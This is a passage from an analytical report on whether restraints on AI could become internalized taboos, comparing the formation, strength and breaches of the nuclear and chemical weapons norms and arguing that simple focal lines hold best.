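# Can restraint on AI become a taboo? Obstacles compared with nuclear and chemical weapons

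## What does it mean for a restraint to be internalized?

States have built many nuclear and chemical weapons but seldom used them. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and gas has been rare on the battlefield since the First World War. Fear of retaliation explains part of this, but many scholars of international relations think that leaders have also come to see such use as wrong, or no longer seriously consider it. Governments, researchers and AI companies now disagree over whether to limit some kinds and uses of artificial intelligence (AI). To judge whether such limits could last as those on nuclear and chemical weapons have, without a constant threat of punishment, one has to distinguish a restraint that people have internalized, or made their own, from one they keep because they must or because it benefits them.

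A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) points out that people disapprove when someone breaks a norm, but not when someone merely departs from a routine. Norms can be bad, since slavery and the divine right of kings rested on norms too. Norms also vary in strength, and a taboo is a norm so strong that actors hardly consider breaking it, whatever the gain.

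An actor internalizes a norm when it takes an outside standard as its own. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, describes an actor that redefines its interests to match the rule, so that it complies out of habit and needs special thought only to break it. Internalized restraint therefore persists without sanctions or immediate advantage, because the actor regards the act as wrong or out of the question. Finnemore and Sikkink give an example from their own field. The journal that published their article had printed only one piece on issues related to gender or women in its first fifty years. They suspect that scholars never thought to submit such work, and do not accuse the editors of rejecting it.

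### From campaign to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, with different people doing the work at each stage.

A norm's emergence depends on "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong convictions about how others ought to behave and an organization through which to promote them. Henry Dunant, a Genevese banker, went through the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Such campaigners often make sacrifices for their cause (suffragettes went on hunger strike), and Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain their motives without empathy, altruism and belief in the cause.

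Once a critical mass of states has accepted the norm, others follow faster and for different reasons. The leading governments, international organizations and campaign networks press the rest with praise, censure and sometimes material sanctions. These states give way because they want to look legitimate at home and abroad, to belong, and to be well regarded by others and by themselves. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, for example, and some forty-eight more did so in the following twenty years. No country took this step before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage groups at home, but countries later did so without it.

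Finnemore and Sikkink read the studies as showing that the threshold is rarely below a third of all states, but it also matters which states have joined. Some are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. About sixty states backed a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it in the middle of that year, and by December 124 states did. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out. This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners, but a ban on an activity that only two or three states carry on could hardly work if one of them stayed out.

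In the last stage, professions and bureaucracies take over from campaigners. Training teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers to value certain things above others, and repetition makes acting on those values a habit. People then need little motive to comply because they no longer question the norm. Few people today, for example, debate whether armies should spare medics. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no good theory of why tipping occurs and cannot predict where it will.

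The number of adherents to a norm does not show whether they have internalized it. A treaty with a hundred signatures may rest only on pressure, so one has to ask why governments signed. Checkel (1999), in *International Institutions and Socialization*, reviews research on how international norms reach domestic politics. He finds that when activists at home and abroad pressure a government, its leaders typically change policy without internalizing the norm, which they treat as another constraint on what they can do. He also describes a second route, in which officials facing a policy failure or an unfamiliar problem look for answers and acquire new interests without pressure from activists, though he says scholars have documented this route poorly. It could matter a good deal for AI, where many officials are presumably still working out what they want.

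### Three states that do not use gas

Alexander Wendt (1999), in *Social Theory of International Politics*, gives three reasons why an actor may observe a norm: others force it to, the norm serves its interests, or it accepts the norm as legitimate. He treats these as degrees of internalization. This report calls restraint "internalized" only when the actor accepts the norm as legitimate, which makes it simpler to compare weapons with AI. It calls the other two kinds "enforced" and "self-interested". Enforced restraint lasts only while others can detect and punish a breach, and self-interested restraint lasts only while the actor expects to lose by breaking it.

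Take three imaginary states, each at war, each with stocks of poison gas, none of them using it.

The coerced state would gain from using gas, because its enemy has no masks and the wind is right. It holds back because a stronger alliance has threatened to bomb its capital the day it fires a gas shell, and it believes the threat. The calculating state faces no such threat. It holds back because the wind would blow the gas over its own infantry. The convinced state faces both the threat and the bad wind, but it holds back mainly because its officers regard gassing people as something their army does not do.

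If the alliance falls apart and nobody will punish the use of gas, the coerced state uses it in its next battle. The calculating state still refrains because the wind could blow the gas back onto its own troops, and the convinced state refrains too. If engineers then develop a shell that keeps the gas well away from friendly troops, the calculating state orders it. The convinced state still refrains because its restraint did not depend on the weapon's flaws.

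| | At the start | Threat of punishment gone | Disadvantage of gas gone too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced state | refrains | uses gas | uses gas |
| Calculating state | refrains | refrains | uses gas |
| Convinced state | refrains | refrains | refrains |

Real cases are harder to sort, and Wendt himself says that no clean line divides force from self-interest, since a state may weigh a threatened punishment like any other loss. Deterrence is a borderline case. A workable rule is to count a restraint as enforced when it depends on someone else's decision to punish, and as self-interested when the loss would come regardless. Hurd argues that a norm changes what a convinced state counts as an interest, so the state feels no conflict when it complies. He therefore considers it inconsistent to say that the state acts against its interests and that this sacrifice proves the norm's power. Measuring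 the sacrifice requires asking what an indifferent state in the same position would have gained by breaking the norm.

In the left-hand column of the table, all three states behave identically at the start, and they might do so for fifty years. A long record of non-use is therefore weak evidence of internalization. Hurd considers five ways of telling the motives apart, beginning with rates of compliance, and finds none of them conclusive. Leaders' own accounts of why they obeyed are suspect, because leaders like to appear either as good citizens or as hard-headed operators. Their excuses when they break a rule are more useful. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed landmines in Korea, which it would not have done if there had been no norm against them. Still, an excuse only shows that the speaker knows what others expect, so the calculating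 state could offer one too.

Better evidence comes from the middle and right-hand columns, which show what happened when enforcement was weak or when breaking the restraint had become less damaging to the violator's interests. As Hurd observes, a restraint that rests on coercion should need heavy spending on surveillance and should fail when the enforcer looks away. Evidence of how policymakers reached the decision is better still. Wendt asks why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas. Probably no state could stop it. One could argue that conquest would do the United States more harm than good, since it would damage the country's reputation and economic dominance already brings it benefits. But Wendt doubts that any policymaker has ever gone through that argument, and if none has, it cannot explain their restraint. To the objection that the United States simply has no use for the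 islands, Wendt replies that ideas about what is worth having are themselves part of the culture, and that the same country was once quite willing to bear the burdens of conquering Native Americans.

The reply only partly answers the sceptic, but it suggests which cases would be the best evidence. In these cases, a state stood to gain from the act and could expect to get away with it, and its private papers show that officials either never raised the option or dismissed it as wrong. Such cases are hard to find, partly because officials write little about a norm that nobody questions. If a cabinet debates using gas at length and decides against it, that is good evidence of a norm but fairly weak evidence of a taboo.

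### Motives change over time

Unlike the three states, real states can change their motives. Hurd thinks that most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later, so a rule that is enforced at first can come to be internalized. He also reports a common finding from the study of organizations, that coercion causes resentment and makes people less likely to comply without force the next time. Both effects seem real. Enforcement probably helps most where those subject to it already partly accept the rule.

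A serious objection to treating internalization as an end point is that internalized norms can be lost. People once took for granted norms that have since disappeared, including two that Finnemore and Sikkink list, racial superiority and imperialism. Checkel describes a milder case, in which European governments agreed in a 1963 treaty that dual citizenship should be prevented, but by 1997 had replaced it with a convention that took no side. States can also abandon a norm more quickly. Wendt holds that most states respect one another's sovereignty because they believe in it, yet revolutionary France and Hitler's Germany rejected the norm after upheavals at home. Even where everyone accepts a norm, people still dispute what it covers and which duty should give way when two conflict.

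Wendt's theory offers a partial answer. Actors who see a norm as part of who they are have a stake in it, so they resist change more than actors who merely profit from it. That seems right, and it is compatible with the objection, since internalized norms usually decay slowly and sometimes collapse. A state that believes in the norm still differs from one that follows it out of self-interest. But a finding that a state has internalized the norm applies to the officers and ministers of a particular period, and may need to be checked again under a new government.

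Even a self-sustaining restraint needs upkeep. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the rules to their soldiers and publicized violations. It is fair to require any AI restraint to survive periods without enforcement, and some real temptation, with only ordinary upkeep of this kind.

### What helps a prohibition take hold

Scholars have suggested several features that make a prohibition more likely to be internalized. Finnemore and Sikkink, who collect most of them, present them as hypotheses for testing, and they are best treated that way.

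The legal scholars Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and Thomas Franck, and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, argue that clear, specific norms work better than ambiguous, complex ones. If people cannot agree on what counts as a breach, they cannot coordinate their disapproval of it.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink proposed that campaigns against a practice are more likely to succeed when it causes bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially where a short causal chain links the act to the injury. They use this idea to explain why the campaign against slavery succeeded while the temperance movement, with many of the same organizers, did not. Opinion turned against smoking in much the same way once people learned what second-hand smoke did to bystanders. Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, disagrees. He argues that gas is no more terrible than other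 weapons that states still use, so its cruelty cannot explain why it was singled out. His later work on landmines fits Keck and Sikkink's view better, because he found that graphic pictures of injuries helped campaigners a great deal. Visible harm seems to help campaigners, but it does not guarantee a ban.

Price explains the prohibition on gas largely by its fit with existing norms, since poison was already prohibited and gas looked like poison. The economist Robert Sugden argues more generally that conventions spread best when people can extend them by analogy. Campaigners can improve the fit by changing how they describe a practice. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little headway until they called it mutilation and classed it as violence against women. Existing norms can also count against a prohibition. The sociologists John Boli and George Thomas name rational progress among the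 central principles of world culture, and a ban on developing a technology conflicts with that principle.

The nearest source on the visibility of breaches is *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990), a study of bans on piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and other cross-border activities. Nadelmann concludes that success depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, as well as on commitment and resources. An activity that nobody can see is not very vulnerable. Visibility should matter as much for shaming as for punishment, since critics need to know whom to criticize.

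Wendt's account implies that a norm is more likely to be internalized if it is easy to follow, though he does not list this as a feature. Most states go through a period in which they follow a norm only because it suits them, and they will drop it as soon as the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. A norm that demands little of them is more likely to last until following it becomes a habit. Dunant's colleagues evidently understood this, because they told military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

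### Four restraints on AI

An AI restraint is a decision not to build, train or use certain AI systems. Of the many that people have proposed, four cover most of the range and differ enough to be worth comparing.

- No AI control over nuclear launch: a human being, never a machine, takes the decision to fire nuclear weapons.
- No fully autonomous weapons: armed forces do not use weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.
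- No frontier development without demonstrated safety: a frontier developer, meaning a company or state programme that trains the most capable AI models, does not go further until it has shown that the next system is safe.
- No superintelligence: nobody builds AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The restraints on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons bind armed forces, which have long experience of rules about what they may not do. The restraints on frontier development and superintelligence bind companies as well as states, so the norm would have to take root among engineers and investors as much as among ministers. In either case, the test of internalization is whether the restraint would last without outside pressure. When a frontier developer stops training a model, outsiders can't tell whether it fears a regulator, expects a faulty product to drive away customers,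 or employs people who think finishing the model would be wrong. They would find out only by seeing whether the developer still held back after the regulator had gone and customers had stopped minding.

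## How did the nuclear and chemical weapons taboos form, and how strong are they?

Since 1945 the United States has fought several wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. These wars are the closest thing we have to a test of internalized restraint, because American leaders could have gained from using the bomb and had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) examines what those leaders said to one another during the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. She concludes that a taboo helped hold them back, but she does not claim that it explains most of their restraint.

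The usual explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence, the fear of retaliation in kind. Tannenwald accepts that deterrence explains why the Americans and Soviets held back against each other from about the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten American territory. But it does not explain American restraint before then, when the United States had a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead. Nor does it explain why Britain used no nuclear weapons in the Falklands War in 1982, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked the forces of nuclear-armed states, perhaps because they expected no nuclear response.

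A government may also hold back because it has too few bombs, lacks good targets or worries about the precedent. If only such considerations mattered, the records should show officials discussing nothing but military usefulness and practical drawbacks. If a taboo mattered, some officials should treat other people's revulsion as a reason not to use the bomb, and others should reject its use as simply wrong. A president who privately favours using the bomb but fears the anger of allies and voters is under enforced restraint, even if those allies and voters believe in the norm themselves.

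### Korea, Vietnam and Iraq

In 1945 American officials faced no taboo against using nuclear weapons. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the atomic bomb as legitimate as any other explosive, and firebombing had already burned much of urban Japan. Some scientists had misgivings, but few officials listened. After the war 80 per cent of Americans told pollsters they approved of the bombings.

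Five years later, in Korea, anyone who wanted to use the bomb had to argue for it. When Chinese troops entered the war in November 1950 and threatened the American-led forces with disaster, President Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons several times and decided against them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, gave military reasons. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for Europe, they saw few targets in Korea, and they feared that the bomb would no longer deter anyone if it was used and failed to decide the war. A State Department official warned that the world would react far more strongly to an atomic raid than to a conventional one with the same results, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Truman himself seems to have had moral objections. He refused to attack a dam on the Yalu River that only a nuclear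 weapon could break, and he later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

Tannenwald points out that the military reasons were not independent of the moral ones. Officers who favoured the bomb found plenty of targets, while those who opposed it found none. American forces were also unready to use atomic weapons on a battlefield, partly because Truman had been reluctant to plan for it. These are good reasons not to subtract the military reasons and call the remainder the taboo. But the influence could also have run the other way, since an officer who honestly saw no targets would have opposed the bomb for that reason alone.

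Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. By the time he took office in January 1953, the stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to more than a thousand, so scarcity no longer limited him. The National Security Council discussed using atomic weapons in Korea seven times that spring. Eisenhower told the council that the "tabu" on them would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that they could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time. They said this privately to colleagues, so they were hardly bluffing an enemy. Yet in May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed, and a few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms.

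The Korean War is therefore good evidence that a norm against using nuclear weapons existed by 1953, but poor evidence that it would have held. Tannenwald says that the weapons went unused partly because China decided to settle, and that the taboo mainly gained time.

Vietnam is a harder test because the United States lost. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also said fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials did worry that a nuclear strike would bring China into the war, which supports the sceptics, but the Joint Chiefs thought that risk much smaller than civilian officials did.

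Many of those civilians rejected nuclear weapons without weighing the risk. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy threatened first use. In 1967 a White House memo listed seven ways of speeding up the war and called the nuclear one "virtually unthinkable". The clearest evidence comes from Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would only propel conventional ones. In one version the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects or location.

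Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, had fewer scruples. That autumn his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, drew up a plan for a large attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon dropped the plan after huge protests against the war. The evidence is unclear, since Nixon liked to boast and Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained from using nuclear weapons if he could have done so in secret. If she is right, he resembled a state that forgoes gas only because it would be punished for using it.

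By the 1991 war against Iraq, nuclear options did not even reach political leaders for discussion. President George H. W. Bush had decided the previous December that he would not reply with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas. John Sununu, his chief of staff, reportedly explained that "we just don't do things like that". But the United States could win without nuclear weapons, so its leaders gave up little by following the norm. Tannenwald replies that the country had such good conventional weapons partly because earlier leaders had looked for alternatives to nuclear ones. Even if that is true, the real test of the norm was those earlier decisions rather than the 1991 war.

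Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo also made other destructive methods look more acceptable by comparison during the Gulf War. Officials who would not consider even the smallest nuclear weapon were willing to destroy Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died from the resulting disease and shortages. Coalition forces also used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to small nuclear blasts.

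### How the nuclear taboo formed

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that the nuclear taboo developed largely against the wishes of the strongest state, the United States. The American government wanted to keep the right to use nuclear weapons in its defence, and it resisted every attempt to ban their use. Pressure for a ban came from a worldwide antinuclear movement, from states without nuclear weapons, and from the United Nations, where those states had a majority. States without nuclear weapons had an interest in the norm because they could not deter a nuclear attack by threatening one of their own.

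This pressure had some force because Washington and Moscow were competing for allies in the Cold War. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting nuclear weapons apart from all others. By 1954 most Americans opposed using them first, and in 1958 Eisenhower estimated that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of his own country opposed his nuclear policy. The strategic stalemate with the Soviet Union, which is central to deterrence theory, became a factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), dates the taboo's rise to 1953–1960 and its institutionalization to 1960–1989.

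Chance also played a part. Truman put the bomb under civilian control and proposed international control of atomic energy, and both steps marked the bomb as special. Price and Tannenwald suggest that the history might have been quite different if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

The traditional military view, that a weapon is neither good nor bad and should be judged by how it is used, competed throughout with the view that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong. The second view prevailed. It was simpler, and using even a small nuclear bomb would clearly violate it. Tannenwald argues that nobody could have deduced this rule from the weapon itself, and the attitudes of 1945 support her claim.

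The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons first in war, but it has never forbidden owning them or preparing to use them, and it allows some threats. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promise not to acquire them, while Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States may keep theirs pending complete disarmament. The World Court advised in 1996 that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was generally illegal, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

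### How the chemical taboo formed

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, before anyone had made a gas shell, government delegates agreed not to fire projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, largely because they did not think the promise mattered much. It bound the signatories only in wars with one another. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, a chapter in *The Culture of National Security*, trace the whole later prohibition on chemical weapons to this agreement.

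Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, and all the main powers were soon using gas. The Germans argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. The question might have lapsed after the war if the chemical industry had not exaggerated the danger to win tariffs, which alarmed the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, overrode them and proposed an absolute ban. The other delegates accepted it because they thought it only repeated the earlier promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare.

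The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical weapons in war. The protocol did not forbid possession, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Diplomats justified each agreement by pointing to the one before, so a promise that few had taken seriously gained authority through repetition. A weak early rule on AI may therefore be worth having. But gas was a new weapon in 1915, few armies depended on it, and governments gave up little by promising not to use it.

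Italy sprayed gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935–36, and many people expected the next European war to begin with gas attacks on cities. In the Second World War, the main European belligerents did not use gas against one another on the battlefield, but Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered Jews and others with it in extermination camps. Price and Tannenwald report that historians widely agree on three causes of the battlefield restraint in Europe: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and their publics found gas abhorrent, and the armed forces were unprepared for gas warfare.

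Fear of retaliation clearly explains much of the restraint in Europe. Price and Tannenwald do not deny this, but they ask why governments feared gas more than firebombing, which they used against one another for years despite retaliation. They also attribute the lack of preparation partly to the norm, because law and public hostility had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. This is the same argument as the one about missing targets in Korea, but it is stronger here because armies had twenty years to adopt gas and did not.

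The war in the Pacific is a better test of the two explanations. According to Price and Tannenwald, Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind, and gas would have been extremely effective against its soldiers in their caves and tunnels, yet the Americans never used it. This looks like internalized restraint, but General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses his case to argue that a taboo constrains a leader much less when it conflicts with another norm he feels bound by. A commander's duty to his own troops is presumably such a norm, and the conflict is bound to arise in a bloody war.

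States first banned the possession of chemical weapons, and not just their use, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they signed in 1993 and which took effect in 1997. It defines a chemical weapon by what its owner intends to do with the chemical, forbids making or keeping one, and requires members to destroy their stocks under inspection. Nearly every state has joined. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stocks, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, confirmed that no declared stockpile remained. That does not rule out undeclared stocks, and North Korea and Egypt never joined the convention.

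| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of a norm | Hague declaration of 1899, before the weapon existed | After the first use; US leaders speak of a taboo by 1953 |
| Where it started | International conferences | Mainly US politics, with pressure from foreign states and campaigners |
| Place in the armed forces | Most armies never fully adopted gas | Central to US plans since the late 1940s |
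| Treaty against use | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | None that the nuclear-armed states accept |
| Treaty on possession | All members must destroy their stocks | Most states may not acquire them; five may keep them for now |
| Use in war since 1945 | Iraq, Syria and others | None |

In 1996 Price and Tannenwald judged that the nuclear norm was probably stronger and more widespread than the chemical one, although the chemical norm had far more law behind it. Events since have supported them. It follows that a treaty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong norm, and that the strongest prohibition on any weapon formed around nuclear weapons, which generals fully intended to use.

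### What the public would accept

Eisenhower and Nixon feared the public's reaction, so it matters whether they judged it correctly. Americans have grown less comfortable with the atomic bombings of Japan. According to War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, only 4.5 per cent of those polled just after the war opposed dropping either bomb, and 22.7 per cent wished that Truman had quickly dropped many more. By 2015 opposition had risen to 14.4 per cent, and only 2.9 per cent still wanted the extra bombs. However, these answers concern one past decision, and people may feel differently about a war they are in.

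Researchers try to get round this with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of an imaginary crisis. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) asked a sample of American adults to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians, but their chances of success varied between groups. Roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one. The paper concluded that the aversion was weak, and that military usefulness mattered more to the public than any taboo.

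Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave another sample of Americans a choice more like Truman's. In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade, losing perhaps 20,000 American soldiers, or use a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Some groups read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill two million. About 60 per cent of those who read the higher figure approved of the strike.

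*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) reviews the research that followed. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. But people everywhere preferred conventional weapons when these worked just as well, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Other results go against the sceptics. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the experiment with added questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against attacking civilians significantly restrained opinion. Several teams found less support for nuclear use once respondents had read about its disadvantages. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area, which suggests they object to the weapon itself as well as to civilian deaths.

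Critics also doubt the method. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes, and they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. A more basic problem is that experimenters have to present the nuclear option to respondents, whereas in Vietnam and the Gulf the taboo worked mostly by keeping officials from raising it. Approval of a strike that a president has already proposed tells us little about whether any president would propose one. Still, 60 per cent is a large share, and it is hard to believe that these respondents regard nuclear use as out of the question.

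The surveys count more heavily against the idea that public anger enforces the norm. An American planning document quoted in Schwartz (2024) assumed that Americans would probably rally behind their own government in a nuclear war, while foreigners, especially Western Europeans, would be more likely to doubt its justice. But later experiments in the United States and India, which the security website Lawfare describes, found that support for a nuclear strike was no lower when an allied or partner country carried it out. Support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and people might answer differently if they expected nuclear retaliation, but Tannenwald's cases are also wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. Leaders today may be holding back because they overestimate public opposition, and that restraint could weaken quickly if they learned how permissive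 the public is.

Some people who oppose nuclear use object to all nuclear weapons, while others object to killing civilians on a large scale. Until recently the two objections led to the same conclusion, but Goddard and Larkin argue that newer weapons may divide the two groups. The main American land-based missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead and lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. They cite an estimate that an attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the older weapons and perhaps as few as 700 with accurate, low-yield ones. People who object only to mass slaughter might accept such an attack, while those who object to all nuclear weapons would still have reason to oppose it.

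Campaigners have made this problem worse by often calling nuclear weapons inherently indiscriminate, which invites the reply that a precise one is acceptable. Goddard and Larkin expect both camps to keep arguing and recruiting allies, and they decline to predict who will win. The simple line against all nuclear weapons has held despite earlier small bombs, including Cohen's. It would be safer if its defenders relied less on the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate, since engineers can change that.

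### Breaches of the chemical norm

States have tested the chemical norm by breaking it, which none has done with the nuclear norm. During the war of 1980–88, Iraq used gas against Iran and denied it until the last year, when it claimed a right to defend its territory while still professing to support the general rule. Its foreign minister told Western questioners that they lived on "a civilized continent" and might see the matter differently. Price and Tannenwald see even this case as evidence that the norm was growing stronger, because Iraq did not repeat the old German argument that gas is no worse than shells. They are right that this argument had gone out of use, but Iraq's denials, like any excuse for a violation, do not show that it had internalized the norm.

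Other governments also did little about Iraq's chemical attacks. An American Legion (2013) article on the war in Syria, published by the veterans' organization, contrasts the Reagan administration, which played down those attacks, with President Obama, who treated chemical weapons as a "red line", and argues that a norm needs somebody to uphold it when a state breaks it. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. Obama threatened air strikes, and under a deal between the United States and Russia, the Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

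Syria had not handed over all its chemical weapons, and it went on using gas. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several sarin and chlorine attacks, including a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in 2018. The United States launched missiles at Syrian bases in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights. The government denied the accusations and stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Punishment was late and uneven, and Syria behaved much as one would expect of a state that had only ever held back because others forced it to.

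The violations in Ukraine appear to be less serious. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and riot-control gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. The convention allows police to use riot-control gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW reported in November 2024, and again in February and June 2025, that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a common tear gas, but its teams had no mandate to say who had used it. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia's use of chemical agents had become widespread and routine, which Russia denies. One would expect the norm to weaken first for tear gas, because soldiers can tell themselves that it hardly counts as a chemical weapon.

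### How much of this is internalized?

For nuclear weapons, the best evidence concerns a fairly small group, the senior American officials of the 1960s and of 1991. Several of them thought nuclear use was wrong, and by 1991 most did not consider it at all. Eisenhower, who governed before these two periods, and Nixon, who governed between them, held back at least partly because others objected. American restraint was therefore internalized under some presidents and enforced under others, though from outside it looks like one unbroken habit. Luck also helped in 1953.

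The evidence is far thinner for other countries. Tannenwald says that an open democracy may be an easy case for her argument, and that states such as Israel and Pakistan may respect the taboo only as a concession to others. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has threatened several times to use nuclear weapons but has not used them. Fear of the American response would explain that as well as a norm would, and historians cannot yet read his papers. No nuclear-armed state has faced conquest with the bomb as its last resort, so nobody knows whether the taboo would hold then, though it probably would not in every case.

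The chemical norm has gone further than the nuclear one in that dozens of armies no longer own gas, train with it or plan for it, and their officers would probably find an order to use it bizarre. But it has held less well, since governments fighting for survival, or fighting people they regard as beneath the rules, have broken it repeatedly. The armies that have deeply internalized the norm gave up little, because they had other weapons that served the same purpose, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint would last if they had a strong reason to use gas.

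The nuclear taboo is stronger but narrower than people tend to assume. Nine states keep nuclear arsenals, and Goddard and Larkin note that practically all are modernizing them. In 2017, 122 states backed a treaty that forbids possession as well as use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The prohibition on using nuclear weapons has thus lasted for decades alongside enormous efforts to build better ones. By contrast, the proposed restraints on frontier AI development and superintelligence forbid building a system in the first place. The chemical weapons convention is the closer precedent for these restraints, and it came ninety-four years after the first promise not to use gas.

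## What act would an AI restraint forbid?

The nuclear and chemical norms forbid acts that are hard to mistake for anything else. A nuclear explosion in a war, for example, is plainly the use of a nuclear weapon. An AI restraint can hardly become a taboo unless people can recognize the act it forbids, and a ban on superintelligence, or on frontier development without demonstrated safety, does not identify an act that is so easy to recognize.

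### Why simple lines hold

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why some limits hold between enemies who can barely communicate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose the booth because they expected the other person to choose it, not because it had any special merit as a meeting place.

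Two armies that both want to keep a war limited must each guess where the other will stop. The most likely place is one that both can see, such as a river, a border or a whole class of weapons. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that both sides understand "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" would require them to settle how much, where and against whom during the war, by watching what the other side fired. A focal line is a boundary that parties settle on because it is simple and conspicuous.

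A focal line also makes small breaches serious. Once an army fires even one tiny nuclear shell, it has passed the only obvious stopping place, and its enemy cannot tell where it will stop next. If the limit were instead an agreed quantity, exceeding it by a tenth would move the army only a little along a scale, and the enemy might well let it pass or do the same. This helps explain why American planners in 1965 refused even a nuclear device that would have exploded on American soil.

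Nuclear testing shows the difference between a numerical limit and a complete ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. American officials later said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought the officials had overestimated the explosions because they misjudged the local rock. The test ban treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion, however small. It has never entered into force, yet from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. Self-interest explains much of this, since the older nuclear powers already had data from hundreds of tests. The simpler rule has not ended all disputes, because the United States has accused Russia and China of explosions too small for outsiders to detect. But nobody had to measure North Korea's tests to know that they were the kind of act the treaty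 forbids.

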